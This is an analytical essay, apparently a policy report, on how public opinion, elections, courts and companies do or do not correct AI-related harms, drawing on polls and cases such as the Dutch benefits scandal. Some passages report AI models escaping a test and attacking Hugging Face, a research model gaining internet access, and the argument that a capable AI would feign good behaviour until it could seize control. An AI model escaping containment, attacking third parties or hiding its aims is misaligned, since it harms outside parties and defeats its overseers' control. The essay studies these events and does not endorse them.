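Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. AI fits the second condition well but may not fit the others, because many people fear for their own jobs and reporters keep having new models to write about. Interest in AI may therefore fade more slowly than interest in most problems, or return more often.

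The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the events that start such cycles. His paper *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event gives groups who already wanted change a chance to argue that existing policy has failed, and their opponents can no longer keep the subject quiet.

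Birkland found that a disaster's effect on policy depends heavily on who is ready to use the opportunity. After earthquakes, engineers and scientists came to Congress with proposals for reducing future damage. There was no comparable group of experts on hurricanes, and after those Congress mostly debated relief for the victims. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

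Three Mile Island shows what can happen when nuclear plants don't share the lessons of earlier incidents. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments before they found the fault. The operators at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, never received a clear warning about it. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at their plant, and they made much the same mistake. Within just nine months of that widely publicized accident, the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share such lessons.

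### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI often talk about "warning shots", meaning limited harms that alert people to larger ones. Some of them expect governments to do little until one occurs. They argue that politicians find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger nobody has seen, but that after a visible failure politicians can say they are responding to something that happened. A public event also lets everyone see that others are alarmed, which makes it easier to speak up.

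Polling from shortly before the summer of 2026 fits the idea that people already hold the relevant beliefs but don't act on them. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, only slightly higher than the share among other voters.

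Critics reply that people can learn from an event only if they already have some idea of what it would mean. Someone with no view about how a dangerous AI would behave can't judge whether an event is evidence of one. Suppose an AI system that runs hospital equipment causes deaths in several cities. Local reporters might at first blame a power cut in one city and a faulty software update in another. By the time investigators find the common cause, many people will have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story. Repeated incidents could even make the public calmer, since people may come to see them as normal.

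The history of nuclear power partly supports the critics. By 1979 Americans had feared nuclear war for a generation. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, opened twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island, so viewers already had a story that the news could confirm.

A second worry is that, because the media are divided, supporters and opponents of a technology may hear different accounts of the same accident, as Fox News and CNN viewers did of the pandemic. A third is that AI causes so many kinds of harm that people may disagree about which event is the warning. Some are watching for mass unemployment and others for deepfakes, damage to children or a loss of human control, whereas Americans in 1957 had one main rival to fear.

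The best-known case of a shock that led to a race came the same year. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It harmed nobody, and the Soviets had announced beforehand that they planned to launch one. But many Americans concluded that a rocket able to lift a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead to their cities. Within a year Congress had created NASA and passed a large federal education spending program. Politicians also warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favor, which turned out not to exist. Public alarm led to fast action, some of it useful, but the aim was to develop the technology faster. A frightening AI incident could have the same effect if people conclude that a rival country must not develop advanced AI first.

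An older objection, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that no warning may come. A system capable of taking control would have reason to behave well until it was sure of succeeding. Current models weaken this argument because their abilities are so uneven that a model can be skilled enough to break out of a test but not skilled enough to hide it.

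### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The immediate damage was limited, but observers considered it the first real case of an AI developer losing control of its system in the way researchers had long feared, and many called it a warning shot.

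The public learned about the attack in pieces. It began on July 11, according to Reuters reporting cited in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an unusually automated attack, but didn't know who was behind it. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. In August, a review by the research institute METR found that the attack was much bigger than previously thought, with about 700 agents taking part over six days instead of one or two (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). This fits Birkland's definition poorly, because it requires everyone to learn of the harm almost at once.

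The incident was also hard to interpret, as critics of warning shots would predict. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes a public split over whether OpenAI was confessing or advertising. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that talk of a model "going rogue" moved the blame from the company to its product. Even OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced the break-in to models that used unintended methods to solve hard tasks.

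### What the polls recorded

No pollster seems to have asked the public the same question about AI escaping human control shortly before July 21 and again shortly after. The closest test is Quinnipiac's question about AI's effect on people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March (Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)) and 53% in September, and the share expecting more good was 34% both times.

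If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the change in the first figure could be anything from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 2. That range rules out a shift like the one after Three Mile Island. But the question was badly suited to the event, because a person could read about the attack, conclude that AI companies can't control their models, and still expect no change in her own daily life. In 1979 pollsters asked directly whether to build more nuclear plants.

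Comparing different polls would mislead here, as it would with data centers. In May, 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). After the incident, Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported that half of voters thought so, and Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gave the Associated Press and NORC figure of 64% mentioned earlier. The lower figures are more likely due to differences in wording and answer choices than to a rogue AI having reassured people. YouGov's three answers add up to 100%, so its figures don't include people who weren't sure.

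Other polls point to growing worry on one side of politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share concerned about this outcome has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in late September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The shift against data centers, by contrast, occurred in both parties. The partisan gap over AI risk fits the worry about divided media, but it could have opened at any time in three years, so the Hugging Face incident may have had nothing to do with it.

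Better evidence may already exist. Researchers at Rutgers and Northeastern surveyed American adults between July 5 and August 1, and OpenAI made its disclosure on July 21 (Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026)). They could compare people who answered before the disclosure with those who answered after it, much as Graham and Svolik compared early and election-day voters in Montana. The two groups would have to be alike in other ways, which is harder to ensure in an online sample recruited to fill quotas. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished the second wave of its panel on July 19, two days before the disclosure. If it questions the same people again, their earlier answers will provide a good baseline, though many other events will have happened by then.

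### Attention moved more than belief

The incident may have affected how much people cared about AI more than what they believed about it. In the Navigator polls described earlier, AI rose among the public's top issues mostly after August. If the attack had been the main cause, most of the rise should have come by then. It came after public warnings about rogue agents had started an argument over safety and competition with China. This fits Birkland's account, in which an event matters because people who already want change keep bringing it up, better than the idea that a disaster changes opinion on its own. An election campaign was also under way and may have drawn attention to AI independently of the incident.

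Campaigners have tried to use the Hugging Face attack. In July and August the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI to focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one argument for safety rules worked with both liberal and conservative men and women. The argument began with present problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, went on to the attack, and ended with possible catastrophes. Focus groups can't show how many people would change their minds, and a consultancy has an interest in finding a message that works. Still, the argument gave people a context for understanding the attack, which is the preparation that critics of warning shots recommend.

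Some evidence also supports the claim that many harms divide attention. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. People in the larger group might see the attack as a reminder that criminals could use such models, and favor stricter rules for users over stricter tests for developers. But people can have both worries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans were worried about models acting on their own to harm people.

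A more easily understood incident drew a stronger reaction. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images, and people could see what was wrong with that without a theory of AI risk. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) found a more viscerally negative response to this than to anything else in the survey. The response crossed the usual political lines, although opinions of Grok otherwise depended largely on what people thought of Musk. The poll had no earlier measurement, and its question described the incident before asking for a reaction, so it can't show how much the incident changed opinion.

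The polls show no sign that Americans responded to the July attack as they did to Sputnik, by wanting to go faster. More than three-quarters of respondents to the September Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down or stop until someone could check that powerful systems were safe. An American company's model had attacked another company, so the attack gave people no new reason to think a rival country was ahead. A breakthrough or a cyberattack from China would be a closer parallel to Sputnik and could produce a very different response.

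## From public opinion to decisions about AI

By the autumn of 2026, more Americans cared about AI than a year earlier, and most wanted stricter rules for it. Their opinion can change a decision only if a legislator, judge, regulator or chief executive shares their concern or fears the consequences of ignoring it.

### How opinion puts pressure on decision-makers

A politician can safely ignore a view that most voters hold if it won't affect how they vote. The influence of public opinion therefore depends heavily on salience, the importance people give an issue. Gold reported that AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters. The poll was for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician known for supporting AI regulation, who had no reason to understate the issue's importance.

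Politicians who ignore an issue voters care about risk losing votes at the next election, but each voter has only one vote to cover everything a candidate stands for. Organized groups can press a single issue between elections by lobbying, suing and donating. They speak for their members and donors, though, and an industry with billions at stake usually organizes more easily than a public in which each person has a little at stake.

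Courts can overturn a decision that most voters have never heard of. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the use of SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to predict welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. The campaigners who sued needed a good legal argument more than public support.

Customers can also put pressure on a company. In April 2025, ChatGPT users complained that an update had made the chatbot flatter them and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. That August, OpenAI replaced the same model, GPT-4o, with a newer one, but quickly brought it back for subscribers after some said they missed its warmth. Customers ask for what they like, which may not be what is safe. And someone who loses welfare payments because of an AI system isn't its customer, so they can't apply pressure by cancelling a subscription.

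A project that needs land also needs some local consent. In 2017, Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a Toronto district full of sensors to help manage energy, parking and waste. Residents and activists fought the plan for three years over privacy and surveillance, and the company abandoned it in May 2020. It blamed the economic uncertainty of the pandemic, so the opponents may have delayed the project long enough for the pandemic to end it.

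### How far policy follows the majority

Political scientists disagree about how much influence ordinary people have on policy. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public and the government adjust to each other, much as a thermostat and a heater do. In simplified form, the model has two equations:

demand for more = preferred policy − current policy

change in policy = k × demand for more

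The number k is how strongly the government responds. Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 60 on a 100-point scale and current rules are at 20, so demand for stricter rules is 40. If k is 0.25 a year, the government raises strictness by 10 points in the first year. After three years, the rules are at about 43 and demand has fallen to 17, even though people still want a strictness of 60.

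Most polls ask whether there should be more or less regulation, so they measure the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have. If support for more regulation falls after a new law, it could be because people got some of what they wanted, though it might look as if they had lost interest. If k is zero, demand for more regulation stays high until people change their minds.

Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on government spending, most clearly on defense. The model works only if people notice what the government does. His later research with Stuart Soroka on the United States, Britain and Canada suggests that the public responds less clearly to policy where several levels of government share power. That could be a problem for AI policy, since an American who hears about a strict California law may not know whether it applies to her.

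Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a much gloomier conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They checked whether each of 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys between 1981 and 2002 happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the preferences of middle-income people, people at the 90th percentile of income and major interest groups. The preferences of middle-income people had almost no independent effect once the analysis accounted for those of the affluent and interest groups.

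Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reexamined the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 proposals where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the result can't be distinguished from an even split. Gilens and Page reasonably reply that people who get what they want only when richer people want it too have little power of their own. The dispute is hard to settle with these data because the two groups' preferences are so similar.

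Gilens and Page also found, more importantly for AI, that even when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. American government has many points at which somebody can block a proposal, so inaction is common no matter who wants change. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips similarly found that state policies matched majority opinion only about half the time, though more often on salient issues.

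### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is probably the best-known case of an algorithm contributing to the fall of a government. The tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance. For years it interpreted the law so strictly that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share might have to return a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros.

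In April 2013, a television program revealed that Bulgarian gangs had been collecting Dutch benefits, and the outcry led politicians to demand tougher checks. The tax authority had begun using a model that gave each application a risk score, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. An applicant's foreign nationality could raise the score.

| Date | Event | Time since April 2013 |
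|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The tax authority stops paying hundreds of parents who used one childminding agency | About a year |
| August 2017 | The national ombudsman reports that it treated 232 of these families unfairly | 4 years, 4 months |
| September 2018 | The broadcaster RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* bring the affair to national attention | 5 years, 5 months |
| October 2019 | The highest administrative court abandons the all-or-nothing interpretation, which it had upheld for years | 6 years, 6 months |
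| December 2019 | Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible, resigns | 6 years, 8 months |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry publishes *Unprecedented Injustice* | 7 years, 8 months |
| January 15, 2021 | Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigns | 7 years, 9 months |

Counting from 2013 understates the delay, because some families had received ruinous demands earlier. Even by that count, about 70% of the delay had passed before most people could have known of the scandal. The public couldn't respond to the harm while it was hidden in thousands of separate letters, in which officials told individual families that they had broken the rules. Many of the parents had low incomes or immigrant backgrounds, and officials treated them as suspected fraudsters, so neighbors and reporters had reason to doubt their complaints.

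The algorithm helped decide whom to check, but officials and judges enforced the rule that ruined people. Switching off the model would have left that rule in place. Public pressure also contributed to the harm, because the 2013 crackdown responded to real anger about fraud, and a strong government reaction to one outcry can cause another.

Voters played a small part in the correction, which came mostly from the ombudsman, journalists, a few persistent members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry. The resignation came two months before a scheduled election, in which Rutte's party again won the most seats, and he remained prime minister. Many families waited years longer for compensation.

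### Britain's exam algorithm

A British grading algorithm caused uproar in August 2020 and was withdrawn within four days. The pandemic had forced schools to cancel exams that spring. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then used a formula based largely on each school's past results to decide how many of its students would get each grade. A strong student at a historically weak school could be marked down because earlier students there had done poorly. For very small classes, which are more common in private schools, Ofqual relied on the teachers' predictions.

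When students in England received their A-level results on August 13, about 39% of the grades were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested outside the Department for Education. On August 17, Ofqual and the government abandoned the formula and gave students their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

The people affected by Ofqual's grades found out almost at once. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, their families lived in every MP's constituency, and nobody could accuse them of fraud. Universities were filling their places that week, so a correction in September would have come too late for many. Ofqual already had the teachers' grades to use instead, and Scotland's government had made the same change six days earlier. The Dutch authority, by contrast, would have had to reopen years of individual cases.

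A fast correction can introduce new errors, especially when a deadline leaves no time to test the alternative. After this one, nearly 40% of A-level grades were A or A*, up from about a quarter in 2019, and some universities had more qualified applicants than places.

An AI system that wrongly refuses thousands of people over several years is likely to produce a delay like the Dutch one, however attentive voters are. Publishing error rates, or telling everyone affected that others have the same problem, would make the situation more like the British case.

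### The votes on data centers

In November 2026, Americans voted directly on 41 local measures concerning data centers. Voters sided against data centers on 40 of them, approving 27 that restricted or opposed data centers and rejecting 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of data centers and other developments.

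Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 votes, and the places that voted seem fairly typical. Across these contests, 77% of voters sided against data centers, and 76% of voters in a national exit poll for NBC News opposed having one in their community. The two figures are close even though a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents have organized. Citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures, as Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

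Opponents also had organizers. In Ohio, Conserve Ohio supported charter changes in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed, several with 70% or more of the vote (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Some of the measures were aimed at existing proposals, while others were precautions by towns whose residents had learned from harm to their neighbors.

Voters in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 people, used Popper's remedy of dismissing officials. After Meta planned a $1 billion data center there, they voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Residents knew which officials were responsible and could remove them without giving up anything else they wanted from a governor or president.

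Not every measure will stop construction. Some of those in Illinois were advisory, as Trapnell notes, and a developer can move to a town that hasn't voted. State governments can prevent such moves by restricting construction statewide. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged rapid construction, but on September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. He was responding to voters six weeks before an election, which he lost to Gina Hinojosa. She wants a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Stanciuc cites Goldman Sachs's estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity.

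Georgia voters exerted pressure through an elected utility regulator. Democrats won two seats on the state's five-member Public Service Commission in 2025, after data centers' effect on electricity bills became a campaign issue. Ruddock reports that they won a third seat in 2026, which gave them control of the commission for the first time in three decades. Few states elect their utility regulators, so voters in most other states have less direct influence over these decisions.

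### Whether AI decided the midterms

Two polls appear to disagree about how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

The results are compatible if the exit poll let people name several important factors and Cygnal asked only for the main one. Someone who voted mostly because of grocery prices could also have considered data centers a major factor. Neither figure shows how many people would have voted differently if nobody had mentioned AI. That number is probably closer to Cygnal's, because most voters who disliked data centers were already going to support their usual party.

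The exit polls give some evidence of this. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates (CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026)). The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said in a webinar that there was little difference between the parties in areas that voted to restrict data centers. Republicans could oppose a data center on a local ballot without helping Democrats, but they couldn't do so in a congressional race. The voters Graham and Svolik studied faced a similar tradeoff, because they had to give up policies they liked to punish undemocratic conduct.

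Candidates treated the issue as important all the same. Democrats with tough positions on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). It was a landslide year for their party, so their victories don't show that the positions helped. But officials who believe the positions helped may act on that belief.

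### Money from both sides of the industry

Much of the money came through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Of that, groups that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules or less power for AI companies spent $44.4 million.

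| Network | Main backers | Results in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm) | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
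| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The last two groups have a record of 11 for 11, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans in a terrible year for the party, as Gage acknowledges. Public First's record is more informative because it backed candidates of both parties on the same issue. Their results followed party lines, which suggests that the national swing mattered more than the money.

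These groups are also a poor proxy for public opinion. The largest backers on both sides were AI companies or people who had grown rich from technology. Leading the Future's candidates lost, but so did most of the Republicans funded by the side that, like the public, wanted stricter rules.

Money can influence lawmakers without deciding an election. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. Bores, one of their main targets, lost his bid for Congress. Nobody can tell from one race whether the spending beat him, but a legislator considering a similar bill may fear the same result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress to this kind of fear. Heavy losses in competitive races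 should weaken that fear.

### Why majorities for regulation produced little federal law

In October 2026, 76% of Americans, including 68% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats, thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*). Yet Congress had passed no general law on the safety of advanced AI. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

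Congress has acted on one narrow problem, the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made this a crime, including when the images are AI-made, and requires websites to remove them. The House passed it 409 to 2. The harm was easy to understand, the victims were sympathetic, and hardly anyone would openly defend publishing such images.

A majority can favor "more regulation" without agreeing on any particular bill. The main dispute has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after state officials of both parties objected. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

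Members of Congress then looked for a compromise. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards requiring the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Someone who thinks the government does too little about AI could support the bill for its audits or oppose it for overriding stricter state rules.

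President Trump is another obstacle. He has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). He can't run for president again, and his voters have many other reasons to support him, so this disapproval puts little political pressure on him.

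Politicians may also have concluded that campaigning on AI doesn't benefit them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2024 survey of 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about automation and AI. Of those surveyed, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and about 43% said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only 3% signed one on Change.org.

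The researchers randomly assigned some participants to read an invented politician's statement about the technology. The optimistic statement reduced demand for government action by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points, and the balanced one raised it by 4 points. So people changed their views in response to the arguments. But those who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The statements also brought people's views closer together, because each had more effect on those who initially disagreed with it.

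Battiston and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the parties' silence. Parties look for issues that divide voters and energize supporters, and talking about AI seemed to do neither. But the demand they call unmet may be weaker than it looks. Saying that politicians should act takes a respondent no effort, and only 24% of participants knew that language models work by prediction. On the other hand, signing required people to leave the survey for another website, which many would skip even for a cause they cared about. A much larger share signed in Social Change Lab's British trial.

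One statement in a survey also can't reproduce a campaign. Two years later, Democrats made data centers a major theme and evidently thought it would help them. They gave voters something local to oppose and linked it to electricity bills, while the survey's statements were about the future of the whole economy.

It is too early to call the lack of a federal AI law a failure of democracy. Voters elected the 2025–26 Congress in 2024, when few candidates were talking about AI, and AI became a prominent issue only in the last months before the next election. Gilens and Page allowed four years for a policy to change, and most of the popular proposals they studied still failed.

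The next Congress will be a better test. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects it to pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with safety standards and mandatory testing. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 32 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks he might sign because the election defeat has shaken his party and AI companies are softening their opposition. If he does, the election will have changed AI policy even though AI decided few votes.

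### Delays to the European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) passed the AI Act, a broad law, in 2024 but then postponed much of it. Its rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or welfare claimants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. They would have required risk assessments, human oversight and records that investigators could check, which might have exposed something like the Dutch scandal sooner.

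In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Technology companies and some national governments had also lobbied for one. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these rules by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. They also agreed to a one-year delay, to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

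There is little sign that the public asked for this delay. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, conducted a month after the Commission's proposal, Germans clearly preferred rules that put safety first. But a delay to compliance dates is hard to turn into a news story and has no identifiable victims on the day it happens. By contrast, the public could easily see the harm in the scandal over Grok's images, and within months the same negotiators added a ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

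### Corrections that didn't pass through voters

Companies sometimes reverse their decisions much faster than governments do. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. When frontier training resumed, it ran without live internet access. The company also added a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it introduced new reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release.

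No election or law forced this pause. The public may have influenced it, though, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and a second escape would have damaged the company's reputation far more. Outsiders can't tell how much this concern mattered compared with the judgment of OpenAI's engineers. They also can't easily judge whether 11 days was long enough, since OpenAI decided what had gone wrong and when it was safe to continue.

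Public anger was more clearly behind an earlier reversal. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed it. Researchers had already been reporting for two years that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned faces. The decisions applied only to those three companies, and Clearview AI, a smaller firm, kept selling facial recognition to the police.

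## What weaker responsiveness does to error-correction

A public that reacts less strongly to harmful decisions corrects fewer of them and takes longer to correct the rest. The long American records give only uncertain evidence that reactions have weakened, but a simple model can show how much a weaker reaction would matter. The effect depends on how close elections are, how fast the harm grows and whether anyone can undo it. A weaker reaction also has some benefits, because the public is sometimes wrong.

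### The chance of removal

Suppose the governor responsible for the faulty welfare-screening program is running for re-election. The chance that she loses is:

chance of removal = Φ((e × h − m) ÷ σ)

Here h is the severity of the error, as far as voters know it. Responsiveness, e, is how many percentage points the governor's lead shrinks per unit of severity. Her lead before the error came to light is m, and σ is the typical size of swings from chance events before election day. Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the result into the probability that she loses, which is 50% if the error exactly erases her lead and higher if it puts her behind.

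She might have lost even without the error, so the chance of removal overstates the error's effect. Electoral discipline is the chance of removal with the error minus the chance without it. In these three cases, σ is 3 points and h is 1.

| Lead (m) | Responsiveness (e) | Chance of removal with the error | Chance without it | Electoral discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
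| 4 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

When responsiveness falls by two-thirds, discipline falls by three-quarters. A closer election recovers only about a fifth of that loss. A governor with a one-point lead is much more likely to lose, but mostly because she was vulnerable before the error. No other lead would recover more, since discipline is greatest when the lead is half the number of points the error takes off it. In a safe seat, responsiveness hardly matters. With a 15-point lead and a responsiveness of 6, the error raises the chance of removal by about a tenth of a percentage point.

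Hiding an error has much the same effect as lowering responsiveness. If voters learn of only half the harm, discipline in the top row drops from 0.66 to 0.28. Discipline also measures what an official gains by hiding the error completely, so a responsive public gives her more reason both to avoid mistakes and to conceal them. Auditors and reporters therefore matter more as voters become more responsive.

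*Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) separates two benefits of elections. Politicians behave better because they anticipate how voters will respond, and voters can keep politicians who share their interests. The discipline figure describes the incentive behind the better behavior. It doesn't show whether the governor's replacement would be better or would withdraw the screening program.

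The governor's chance of losing depends only on the sizes of e × h and m relative to σ, so smaller swings in the vote don't always weaken discipline. Suppose polarization leaves so few swing voters that the governor loses 3 points for the error instead of 6, her lead is 2 points instead of 4, and chance events typically move the vote by 1.5 points instead of 3. She still has a 75% chance of losing. The weaker effect of unemployment that Moreira found in polarized elections could therefore be harmless if leads and other swings shrank in the same proportion.

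*Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, motivated reasoning always weakens the link between a government's performance and its vote share, but a weaker link alone doesn't show that accountability has suffered. When accountability does suffer, it is usually mainly because voters' beliefs respond less to performance, not because the two sides believe different things.

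### Delay and growing harm

A lower chance of removal also means a longer wait. If each election has a 75% chance of removing the people responsible for an error, removal takes 1.3 elections on average. At 25%, it takes four. With elections every two years, the average wait rises from less than three years to eight, even if voters never forget the error.

The cost of waiting depends on how the harm grows. If the screening program cuts off the same number of households every month, correcting it after 24 months instead of 12 doubles the total harm. But suppose other states keep adopting the program, so the monthly harm doubles every six months. The total after t months is then proportional to:

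2^(t ÷ 6) − 1

Total harm is 3 after 12 months and 15 after 24, so the extra year multiplies it by five. More than half of the 24-month total occurs in the last six months, so even a modestly faster response would prevent much of it.

Harm can't keep doubling for long, because the number of people a program can harm is limited. But software can spread quickly in its first years, when people know least about its faults. A delay as long as the one in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal would give a faulty system time to reach everyone who would ever use it.

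### Harm that nobody can undo

Correcting an error after the event limits future harm and sometimes repairs past harm. The state can repay the 3,000 households, but it can't give a family back the year it spent homeless. Once a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies. If a single event kills many people, removing those responsible won't help the victims.

Voters might still deter such decisions in advance, but deterrence is weak when disaster is unlikely. Suppose a company is considering a release that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if the chief executive would certainly lose his job after a catastrophe, the release gives him only a 1% chance of losing it that way, and he may think a rival is far more likely to ruin him if he waits. The other 99% of the time, the public sees no harm to punish, so a series of reckless decisions can look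 sound until one causes a catastrophe.

Safeguards against irreversible harm therefore have to work before the harm happens. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) argues that nobody can realistically prove an AI model correct in every situation, and that the better aim is to stop any single hidden failure from triggering irreversible harm. It proposes several layers of technical and procedural checks. If three independent checks each stop 90% of dangerous actions, one in a thousand gets through. But if all three rely on the same AI model, they may fail together, and the share that gets through could be closer to one in ten.

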